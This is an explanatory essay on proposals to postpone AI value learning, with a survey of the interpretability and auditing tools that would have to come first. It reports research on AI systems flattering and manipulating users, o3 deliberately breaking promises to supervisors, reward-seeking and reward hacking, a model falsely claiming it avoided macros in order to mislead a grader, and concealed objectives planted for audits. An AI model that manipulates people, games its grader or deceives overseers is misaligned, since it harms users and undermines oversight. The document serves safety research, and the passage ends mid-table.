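# What postponing AI value learning is supposed to wait for

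## The proposal to postpone teaching AI human values

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Much of it relies on value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from their behaviour, statements or approval, and acts on the result. Some researchers think this is the wrong thing to attempt first. They would start with advanced systems that model people as little as possible, use them for limited technical work, and return to human values when better tools exist. Most of the writing behind this idea comes from people at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

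### Value learning and human models

Learning from approval ratings is a simple case of value learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT-4o model that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal. In this kind of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The version that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. In a small trial before the launch, users had liked the new version, while some expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem and that the user ratings had probably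 amplified it.

Value learning needs a human model, meaning any part of an AI system that represents how people think, choose, judge or react. Human ratings cover only the answers people have already rated, so to score well on a new answer, the system must have some representation of what makes people approve. Engineers sometimes build that representation as a separate component. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes experiments in which paid labellers chose the best of several text samples and researchers trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model learned from at most 60,000 labels and then scored the language model's output over about two million training episodes.

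In other cases the human model forms inside a network without anyone designing it. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that language models infer what their users intend, and that altering this inferred intention changes whether a model refuses the same request. Some earlier evidence, from probes, is weaker. Probes are simple classifiers that read a property off a network's internal activity. In 2024 Chen and colleagues used them to recover users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama 2 chat model with accuracies between 0.91 and 0.98. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that counts of words and letter sequences in the conversation do almost as well without a language model. The probes may therefore have picked up the users' wording, which leaves open whether the model represents its users. Experiments that change the representation and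 observe the effect on behaviour are more informative.

A human-model-free system is an AI system built and trained to represent people as little as possible. This is a matter of degree. A program that learns Go by playing against itself comes close to being human-model-free, while a language model trained on human writing is far from it.

### The 2019 case for caution

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI gathered the main reasons for avoiding human models in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Their argument rests on a distinction between actual preferences and procedures for evaluating preferences. The first are what people want upon reflection, which they may not have full access to. The second are stand-ins, such as approval, or what looks good to someone with limited time and information. The aim is to satisfy actual preferences, but a human model captures the stand-in.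 Optimising hard for the stand-in can stop it from tracking actual preferences. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The fine-tuning experiments of the same year are a clear example. The researchers wanted good summaries, and their labellers preferred one trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on a set of forum posts and 84% on news articles. But that model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers had instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but had not mentioned copying, which is also very quick to check. They concluded that the quality they had wanted the model to learn differed from the quality the labellers had evaluated.

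This gap weakens any later inspection of the system's work. Suppose an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level, is designing a mass transit network for a new city. Its developers test it on invented city data, then on stranger data, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting metrics. If the system contains no human model, this is fair evidence that the designs are good, because the system had little to draw on except knowledge of transit. If it does, the designs may fit what people approve of rather than what works, and the developers have only their own approval to judge them by. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audits, and compare it to a student who revises from past exam papers. Avoiding human models does not remove the problem entirely, because developers who reject flawed designs and debug the system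 will, over many rounds, select for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider that pressure weaker, because it acts less often and between versions of the system.

Another argument for postponement concerns bugs. An implementation error changes how a system's behaviour depends on its knowledge, and the worst results require knowledge of what people care about. In a toy example, a system mistakenly optimises the reverse of its objective without limit. This seems less bad if the objective is solving puzzles than if it is satisfying human preferences. Something similar happened in the fine-tuning experiments. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, which would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the term that limits how far the output may drift from natural language. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings,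 so the model learned to write only that, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls the result "maximally bad output". The damage was slight, but the model could find that output only because the reward model had learned what people disliked most.

A good psychological model of people also makes it easier to deceive them, hide activity from them and find loopholes they overlook. In Kumar and Garrabrant's words, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, training a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks from simulated users. In one setting the model acted as a therapist,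 and some users had background descriptions that implied they were gullible or dependent on it. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from context and encourage their harmful wishes, including drug use and theft, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Mixing safety data into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, yet it improved the model's scores on safety tests. The simulated users were language models, and Williams and colleagues accept that their feedback does not represent typical people. They argue that a small minority of real users may resemble the vulnerable ones, and that a small minority is enough for a model to learn this behaviour.

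Training can have a similar effect when the judge is a program. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model. Some copies were trained on documents saying that the grader rewards task completion, and others on documents saying that it rewards honesty. A late version broke an explicit promise to a supervisor 87% of the time after the task-completion documents and 9% of the time after the honesty documents. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The result suggests that training on somebody's judgement tends to produce a model of the judge, although a model of an automated grader is not a model of a human.

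The remaining reasons are more speculative. One is that if an AI system accurately encodes human values and acts to satisfy them, an outsider who wants something from the system can threaten whatever people value. Another is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime", the mistreatment of minds that exist only as computations. A detailed enough model of a person might share whatever makes people morally relevant, including the capacity to suffer. Human models may also produce unexpected agents, which are parts of a system that pursue their own goals. People pursue goals, so predicting them may involve searching through processes that do the same. Kumar and Garrabrant think that human modelling raises this last risk only slightly.

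They did not present the list as decisive, and they added several difficulties. Human preferences are the main source of information about what would be useful, so a system without that information is hard to use well. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them. Modelling people may also be the best way to perform well on many tasks. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who debated the matter with Garrabrant in 2021, thought that human feedback on a system's reasoning was much more likely to lead to safety, even though the system would learn about people from it.

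By then Garrabrant gave most weight to a reason missing from the 2019 post. Overseers who inspect a system's internals have a manageable job if they can treat all reasoning about people as a warning sign. Once the system has legitimate reasons to model people, the overseers must distinguish honest modelling from manipulation, and Garrabrant doubted that they could. Much of the two researchers' disagreement is therefore about how good oversight can get.

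### Two designs that would come first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed the "behaviorist genie". "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI system that carries out a series of orders. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on the alignment reference site Arbital, contrasts it with a "sovereign" that pursues long-term goals on its own. Each order has a limited scope, so the system needs only limited power and can ask its users questions along the way. Explaining to it how to cure cancer safely would be difficult, but perhaps less difficult than explaining everything that people value. A behaviorist genie also models minds, including those of its programmers and of other AI systems, in very limited ways or not at all, though it may understand the material world well enough to invent nanotechnology. To enforce this restriction, developers would need an approved class of crude human models that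 clearly have no inner life, and a reliable way to notice whenever the system models a person, even indirectly through something that people influence. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the restriction is severe and rules out obvious ways to make progress on identifying human values.

STEM AI is a similar design for systems produced by machine learning. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a model trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use transparency tools to check that it considers nothing outside this sandbox. Such a model should be much less able to trick people than one with detailed models of human behaviour, and its work on problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could still bring very large economic and medical benefits. Hubinger did not think the sandbox was sufficient. A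 model that considers only STEM problems could still create other models that consider other things, and the most capable STEM AIs would probably develop goals that conflict with human interests. Developers would therefore have to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or ensure that any such search ignores the longer-term consequences of its outputs. The hope is that either condition is easier to enforce in a model that does not represent people.

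Both designs thus need fairly good tools for inspecting a system's internals before any waiting begins. In the discussion attached to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also disagreed about whether a system can follow orders safely without predicting the people who give them. Christiano saw little hope of defining an instruction like "do no harm" without predicting what the user would describe as harm. He also argued that consulting people about every longer-term decision would quickly become impractical. Yudkowsky answered that a system could learn to avoid needless side effects, and to report the large ones it expects, far more easily than it could learn all of human value.

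### Where the waiting enters

Kumar and Garrabrant asked for more engineering work on safety without human models, alongside the existing approaches, because the little work that avoided human models was mostly theoretical. They did not ask anyone to postpone value learning, and their post does not list tools to wait for or a condition under which value learning should resume.

The idea of a waiting period appears earlier, in MIRI (2017), which set out a strategy by reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. In chronological order, the plan begins with developers who understand their system thoroughly and build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities that the job requires. That system automates a small set of science and engineering tasks, and the resulting technology ends the period of acute risk, in which somebody might cause a catastrophe with AGI. A "stable period" follows,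 during which the relevant actors can "accumulate whatever capabilities and knowledge are required" for sound conclusions about the long run. MIRI expected irreversible decisions under severe time pressure to end very badly, and the stable period is meant to remove that pressure. During this time, decision-makers might develop better judgement and researchers might solve the full alignment problem for autonomous systems, though MIRI gives these only as examples. The plan requires the first system to be limited to certain tasks, but not to be free of human models.

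Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the same order in terms of values. Under this goal, which Yudkowsky proposed, a very advanced AI would do what existing people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better. Arbital recommends it for a project's second AI, after a task-directed first one has removed the immediate danger. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that people of present-day intelligence probably should not attempt it even with a long time to deliberate. On that view, more time would not be enough unless the people doing the work also changed.

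In 2021, Garrabrant acknowledged that human values have to come in at some point, so the approach is in a sense "punting the problem". Garrabrant did not want to rely on such systems forever. Shah did not object to punting as such. A postponement like this is only as good as its exit condition, meaning what must be observed before work on value learning resumes, and none of these documents states one.

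Anyone who sets such a condition has to decide which tools to wait for and what each must be able to do. The main candidates are interpretability (methods for finding out what a trained network computes by examining its internals), formal verification (machine-checked proof that a system meets a written specification), better theory of what agents and goals are, and human enhancement (raising people's cognitive ability by genetic, neural or computational means). Waiting might not bring much progress on any of them. And if the systems available in the meantime represent almost nothing about people, it is unclear how far they can help with a problem about people. Hubinger thought STEM AI could not do alignment work at all.

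## Writing down what the wait is for

An exit condition has to describe what should be different when work on value learning resumes. "Better tools" is too vague, because interpretability, formal verification, theory and human enhancement address different ways value learning can fail, and progress on one may not fix the other failures. Setting the terms of a wait therefore starts with matching each tool to the failure it should fix.

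| Failure of value learning | What goes wrong | Tool | What the tool must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aims | The system behaves well for a reason its developers would reject, such as the presence of a grader | Interpretability | Reveal the aim when the behaviour fits several |
| Implementation errors | The running system departs from its design, as when a code change reverses the reward | Formal verification | Prove that the system as built meets its specification |
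| Not knowing what to infer | Nobody can define exactly what the system should conclude from people's behaviour, statements or approval | Better theory | Define the target and what counts as evidence for it |
| Overseers who cannot judge the result | People approve of results that only look good | Human enhancement | Enable overseers to tell good results from good-looking ones |

Some rows depend on others. A proof that a system meets its specification is of little use if the specification describes the wrong target, so nobody can formally verify a whole value learner before theory has supplied the target. Smaller specifications can be useful sooner. For example, checking that training made highly rated text more likely would have exposed the reversed reward in the 2019 fine-tuning experiments, without any account of what people value. Verification would still be needed after the theory was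 finished. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant point out that developers may build something slightly different from what they designed, so every system close to the intended one has to be safe too.

A theorem shows that people's behaviour does not determine their preferences. More data cannot fill this gap, so theory has to. One source of such theory is agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and good reasoning are.

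The trouble with overseers also affects what a system learns. According to *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, evaluators who misunderstand what an AI system did in a complex task give unreliable feedback, which leads the system to infer their values poorly. The paper proposes modeling the evaluators' beliefs and interpreting their feedback accordingly. This requires a more detailed human model, which postponement is supposed to avoid. Anyone who rules out such a model has to improve the evaluators instead.

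Interpretability, formal verification and theory would make value learning safer for the people who do it now, while human enhancement would change who does it. This difference affects how an exit condition can be written. Present-day researchers can check a proof or test an inspection method, but a condition about enhanced people has to cover whether their judgement has really improved and whether enhancement has altered their values. Enhanced people might also reject the condition, or value learning itself. Yudkowsky later held that people of present-day intelligence should not attempt coherent extrapolated volition. On that view, human enhancement is required for that target however good the other tools become.

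In 2021 Garrabrant sketched a more extreme plan. An AI system without models of humans would help develop brain scanning and enormous computers, and people running as software would then do the thinking. Garrabrant called the plan silly and meant it only as a proof of concept. It shows that, in principle, technology from such a system could let people exercise their own judgement instead of relying on a machine's model of it.

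The table has no row for two of Kumar and Garrabrant's worries: threats by outsiders and mind crime. Anyone who takes them seriously would also have to wait for a theory of bargaining under threat and a theory of which computations matter morally.

### How much a good-looking design proves

The loss of independent audits is the easiest argument to put into numbers. Kumar and Garrabrant ask informally how many of a system's possible outputs are good, among those that look good to people. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the answer once three quantities are fixed. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real system.

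Suppose that 10% of the transit designs a system might produce are good, and that 90% of good designs look good to reviewers. If the system contains no human model, bad designs look good only by accident, say 5% of the time. The probability that a good-looking design is good is then

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67.

Now suppose the system has learned what pleases reviewers, so that 50% of bad designs look good. The same calculation gives

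(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.09 / 0.54 ≈ 0.17.

In a batch of 1,000 designs, 90 good ones look good in both cases, along with 45 bad ones in the first case and 450 in the second. In the second case, the reviewers need a way to reject bad designs that look good. They still recognise good work as well as in the first case, and even if they approved every good design, the probability that an approved design is good would rise only from 0.17 to 0.18.

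This gives a rough standard for a tool. To bring the probability back to 0.67, developers would need a further check that, among designs that already look good, is ten times as likely to pass a good one as a bad one. For example, it could pass 90% of the good designs and 9% of the bad ones. Interpretability might provide such a check, as long as the system has not learned to satisfy it as well.

The argument can be challenged on the calculation's assumption that the share of good designs stays at 10%. Knowledge of people may raise that share, since a transit network has to suit its passengers. If the system with the human model produced good designs about 53% of the time, a good-looking design from it would be as trustworthy as one from the system without a human model. Shah has made an objection of this kind, that losing independent audits matters far less than getting the training right.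 Both sides could accept the arithmetic and still disagree about whether human models do more to raise the share of good designs or to weaken the audits.

Some evidence suggests that the share of bad work that looks good is a real concern. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes systems that oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they have not. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. These observations come from using the systems and don't include a rate that could replace the 50% above.

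### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

Hidden aims have been easier to study experimentally, but whenever a grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend. Højmark and colleagues, whose experiments on promise-breaking in o3 came from a larger study, call the first tendency reward-seeking.

A model may disbelieve a description in its prompt or recognise it as a test, so to measure it, they described the grader's preferences in invented training documents instead, about 4,600 for each preference. Most of the preferences were about programming style and had no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

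An early version of the method failed. The researchers had trained some models to please a particular party, so they knew what the measurement should show. But when they gave a model documents about one party's preference, its behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' written reasoning suggested why. When told that EU law required a certain style, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

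The final method therefore compares two parties with conflicting preferences. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. The gap is how much more often double quotation marks appear in the first copy's code than in the second's. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of o3 from successive stages of training, using 36 retrained copies of each and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others, and the researchers do not know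 why.

The promise-breaking experiments used the same design, with OpenAI's leadership always wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version's rate of promise-breaking was 87% after the task-completion documents, close to its rate before it saw any documents, so these had not taught it to break promises. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports to a regulator, and the gap was again small in the early version and large in the late version.

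In tests, the method usually identified the party that a model had been trained to please, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The gap it measures also grew after training in reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. When Redwood Research trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to do this, the gap on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The results apply to coding tasks and to versions of o3 without safety training, so they do not measure how common the problem is in released models.

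A supervisor who saw only the late version trained on the honesty documents would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that a good score on an alignment test may no longer distinguish aligned models from ones that will behave badly when nobody is grading. Training against the bad behaviour may not help either, if it only teaches the model more about what the grader rewards. An exit condition that consists of good test scores would therefore not rule out this failure.

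### The case that there is little to wait for

Shah, who now heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, would deal with human models through oversight rather than avoid them. In the 2021 debate, Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. A system that designs transistors will learn mostly about transistors even if a person gives it feedback, while one that sells things will learn about people with or without that feedback. Shah's idea of oversight includes not only feedback on a system's reasoning but also searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour, looking for deception among the concepts a network has learned, and examining what the system would have done in other circumstances.

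Shah also doubted that avoiding human models would stay safe for long. A science system far smarter than people, with goals of its own, might seek more resources and quickly learn about the people who controlled those resources. If Shah is right, waiting becomes more dangerous as the systems used in the meantime improve, which is a reason to limit their ability as well as their knowledge.

In a later interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Shah said that no argument makes catastrophic misalignment the default expectation, but several make it plausible enough to work on. Developers are unlikely to train systems on tasks longer than a week or a month. Such training might teach a system to seize whatever reward it can in that time, which is different from the long-term ambition a takeover would require. The o3 results fit this prediction quite well. They show models pursuing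 a grader's approval within a task, but not whether any model has aims beyond it.

A different argument against waiting is that language models have already learned human values. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an essay from 2023, recalls that MIRI researchers used to describe specifying values as a hard problem in its own right. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI illustrated the problem with the scene in *Fantasia* where an enchanted broom, told to fill a cauldron, floods the room. GPT-4 generally does what its users mean, and it can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person. It gives its answers in writing, so people can inspect them. The essay suggests that developers could ask a later model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as a specification of human values.

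Opinions differ about how much this settles. *Alignment will happen by default* treats the good behavior of models such as Claude 3 Opus as evidence against the classic fears. *Alignment is not solved* finds the problem increasingly solvable but notes that o1 often deceived in tests and o3 lied a lot. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but still concludes that the problem is hard and unsolved.

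MIRI's researchers reply that knowing values is different from acting on them. They say they always expected capable systems to understand what people want, and that the hard part is making a system pursue it. They compare this to evolution, since people understand that sex serves reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. The 2023 essay accepts the distinction and does not argue that GPT-4 cares about human values. One of the o3 transcripts, which Højmark and colleagues picked as a striking example, shows the gap. The model planned to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool and then to use it, noted in its reasoning that "This is explicit deception", and went ahead.

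The two positions bear on different rows of the table. If language models can report ordinary human judgements, there is less to wait for under "not knowing what to infer", at least for someone who accepts an average person's judgement as the target. The 2023 essay argues that it is unreasonable to demand more than this to avoid catastrophe. A project aiming at what people would want if they knew more and thought better would still need the theory. Neither standard addresses hidden aims, because a model may give sensible answers to ethical questions only because graders reward them. Anyone setting an exit condition therefore has to choose a standard for the values before judging whether theory has met it.

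### Testing the tools before value learning resumes

Under every version of the condition, tools for safe value learning can be fully tested only on a system that learns values. An inspection method meant to distinguish concern for people from concern for their approval cannot be fully tested on a system that represents neither. Enhanced overseers cannot show that they can judge the results of value learning until there are results. So if nobody may build a value learner until the tools have passed their tests, nobody could ever observe that the condition had been met.

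The obvious solution is to permit weak value learners as test beds. They would be too limited to do much harm, and researchers would preferably install their aims, so that a tool's output could be compared with the known aim. The models that Højmark and colleagues trained to please a chosen party served this purpose. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released another test bed for general use, a copy of a model that exploits flaws in reward models while concealing this objective. Four teams had investigated the original model in an auditing exercise, and their methods later informed audits of production models. Researchers can use test beds like these to measure how often a tool detects a bad aim and how often it raises a false alarm, the two rates that the transit calculation requires.

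These tests provide less evidence about strong systems. Rogero (2026), in the MIRI report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that more capable models exploit their scoring in more sophisticated ways, so a tool that catches crude cheating may miss subtler cheating. Models can also recognise a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap and did what users wanted. Even when researchers deliberately give a model an aim, they can be unsure whether it has that aim, as with the model that was supposed to please users.

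Shah accepts much of this. Researchers can study oversight and interpretability early and improve them by trial and error, but at some point systems become powerful enough to take over, and a system that recognised this point might behave well until then. Shah does not think the success of current alignment methods is much evidence about that stage. According to Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, similarly thinks that companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working once AI exceeds human level.

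One response is to resume in stages, using each generation of value learners to test the tools for a slightly stronger one. This replaces a single exit condition with a series of smaller ones, each of which still requires judging how far the last result applies to the next learner. Writing the conditions in terms of failures rather than favoured methods would also help, because opinions about methods change quickly. For example, Shah says that two or three years before the interview, some researchers wanted to add more alignment research to training data so that models could help with the subject. The prevailing view is now closer to the opposite, partly because a misaligned model could use the same material to evade its overseers.

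A stricter postponement would ban weak value learners too. Some research could continue, since Kumar and Garrabrant note that technical results from approaches based on human feedback may carry over when an algorithm supplies the feedback. The o3 experiments suggest that this research could include the study of hidden aims, because they produced evidence about such aims using a program as the grader. Research on formal verification would lose little, because researchers can plant errors in any training system and see whether a proof exposes them.

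Most of the losses would be in the other two rows. An algorithmic judge is not swayed by flattery, does not get tired or contradict itself from one day to the next, and lacks the dependence that the chatbot therapist of Williams and colleagues learned to exploit in its simulated users. Researchers would have no trained system on which to test theories of how to infer values from inconsistent people, or to see whether better overseers get better results. They would have to judge the tools for those failures by argument alone until they could try them on the first value learner trained after the wait.

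## Judging whether interpretability is good enough

Interpretability will be harder once value learning resumes than while it is postponed. Finding a model of humans inside a system will no longer be a warning sign, so inspectors will have to determine whether the system uses its knowledge of people to serve them or to manipulate them.

A system that puts people's interests first may contain the same model of humans as one that puts their approval first. Williams and colleagues' chatbot therapist recognised gullible users and encouraged their harmful wishes, whereas a good therapist would recognise the same people and be careful with them. An inspector who finds a representation of gullibility inside a network therefore still has to find out what the network uses it for. Given two systems that know the same amount about people and behave alike in ordinary use, the tool must let an inspector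 identify the one that would put people's approval above their interests if these conflicted.

### Garrabrant's line between physics and people

In the 2021 debate with Shah, Garrabrant guessed that after twenty years of serious effort, people might be able to tell a model having superintelligent thoughts about physics from one thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of telling a model that manipulates its overseers from one that honestly cooperates with them. Shah was more optimistic but agreed that oversight gets harder when the desired behaviour is close to manipulation.

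If Garrabrant is right, a tool good enough to check that an AI isn't learning about people during the wait may be far from good enough to justify ending the wait. Even the lower standard lacks a definition. Garrabrant's rough idea was to look for mutual information between a system's internals and facts about people, meaning how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Another participant objected that this bar is too low, because people are physical and a good model of physics already carries some information about them. A better measure would be I(M; H | B), the information that the internals M carry about human facts H beyond what background knowledge B of the physical world supplies. Garrabrant had not meant mutual information as the actual test, and thought that the right concept might not exist yet.

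The system's reasoning about physics may also be hard to interpret. Garrabrant acknowledged that without human feedback on its reasoning, a system might have to use something like evolution to discover how to reason, and that the result could work in an alien way. Inspectors would then have to look for thoughts about people without understanding the system's thoughts about physics.

### How the main methods work

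Each layer of a language model computes activations, which are long lists of numbers, and passes them to the next. Interpretability methods are meant to turn these numbers into something a person can check.

A probe is the simplest interpretability tool. Researchers collect texts that have some property and texts that lack it, run the model on both, and record the activations h at one layer. They choose weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for texts with the property and low for the others. A high score on a new text raises an alarm. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking efficiently enough to monitor models in real time. A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, and training it requires examples both with and without that property. A system built without human models would supply few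 examples of thinking about people, so probes that check for such thinking during the wait would have to come from some other system.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. Researchers developed them because a single neuron, the basic unit of a network, often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

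h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps almost all of the strengths f₁, f₂, … at zero. Each direction is a "feature", and researchers label it by reading the texts on which it is strongest. A sensible label is weak evidence by itself. Researchers cannot tell from the usual summary scores whether a feature comes from anything the network learned, so they also have to try the method on networks with random weights.

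Circuit tracing follows how features affect one another on a particular prompt. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) works through the method on GPT-2, an early, small language model. Researchers first replace each part of the network with a transcoder, a variant of the SAE that learns to reproduce the part's output from its input using only a few features at a time. They can then estimate how much each feature contributes to a given answer and show these contributions in a graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses such a graph to study a sum that Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve with a calculation tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", which the model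 had computed while reading the question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

Other methods train one model to describe another's activations in words. *LatentQA* proposed a decoder that answers open questions, whereas a probe returns only a number or a single word. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) broadened the training to about a million examples. They insert activations into the prompt of a second model and train it to answer questions about them, classify the original text or predict the words around it. They then tested this oracle on models that keep secrets. On twenty models that hint at a secret word but never state it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow concealed instructions, it scored 59% against 52%.

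*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that scores like these are hard to interpret, because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, without reading anything else about the model's state. The secret-word test is less open to this objection, because the word does not appear in the prompt.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works without questions or labelled answers. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a short description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

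‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The finished NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variation in activations. Nothing in this objective requires the descriptions to be true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they contain false claims at a substantial rate throughout training. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more often correct.

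### What the tools reveal about users and graders

Current tools can often detect that a language model is representing its user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language, and that language appeared in the NLA descriptions well before the model began to use it. The model apparently gave too much weight to weak cues that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

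This success would not carry over directly to a human-model-free system. An NLA begins as copies of the model it describes, and copies of a system trained only on mathematics could not write descriptions. Inspectors would have to adapt some other language model or fall back on probes and SAEs, which also work on models that cannot write. Researchers have already probed AlphaZero, a chess program that learned without human games. Tools for language models could therefore improve a lot without making the wait easier to police.

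The most relevant experiment for the harder distinction is small. A user asks Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even numbers. The model always gives an odd number without that line, but almost always gives an even one when it is included. The model never mentions the reward, though the NLA descriptions do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited these descriptions to replace the reward with a penalty, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one point in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and random changes had less effect.

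An inspector of value learners would need this kind of evidence, since it concerns the effect of a belief about the grader and not just whether the model has that belief. However, the researchers had put the reward rule into the prompt themselves and knew what to look for. The model's behaviour on this prompt is also brittle.

In another case, from ordinary training, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a variable to its script stating that it had not. The NLA descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though the model had not written that this was its purpose. A careful reader could have caught this deception without looking inside the model, because the false statement was in the script, but a model that manipulates a person may leave no such statement.

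Tools that read activations can also help inspectors discount good behaviour when a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of Claude's activations showed signs that it suspected a test in 16% of trials that gave it a chance to take destructive actions while coding, although it never said so. In ordinary use the rate was below 1%. These percentages do not measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test. In a blackmail scenario, the method found less suspicion than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because the researchers had sampled only fifty words or word fragments from each long response.

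### Looking for an aim that somebody planted

The usual starting point for testing such tools is a 2025 exercise in which Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams audit a model with a concealed objective. Three of the teams found the objective. The researchers had trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to recommending that people see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. To succeed, a team had to discover the common cause of these behaviors, which was that the model knowingly exploited errors in reward models.

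Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier successes at this task depended on access to the training data. In a later version, automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, including the invented documents, and failed with an SAE trained on other text. The SAE may therefore have been an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents. A value learner might acquire a bad aim from millions of ordinary ratings, in which case there would be no such documents to find.

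Anthropic repeated the exercise without giving auditors the training data. Automated auditors with an NLA found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts, while auditors with other tools found it in less than 3%. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found NLA descriptions that connected this with known biases of reward models. The result depended on the layer the NLA read. Descriptions from an NLA for a later layer often included individual biases but never the reward models behind them.

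In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools on a wider range of targets. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per attempt. The table gives overall success rates for some of the tools. "Generated prompts" means another model wrote many varied inputs for the investigator.

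| Tool | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
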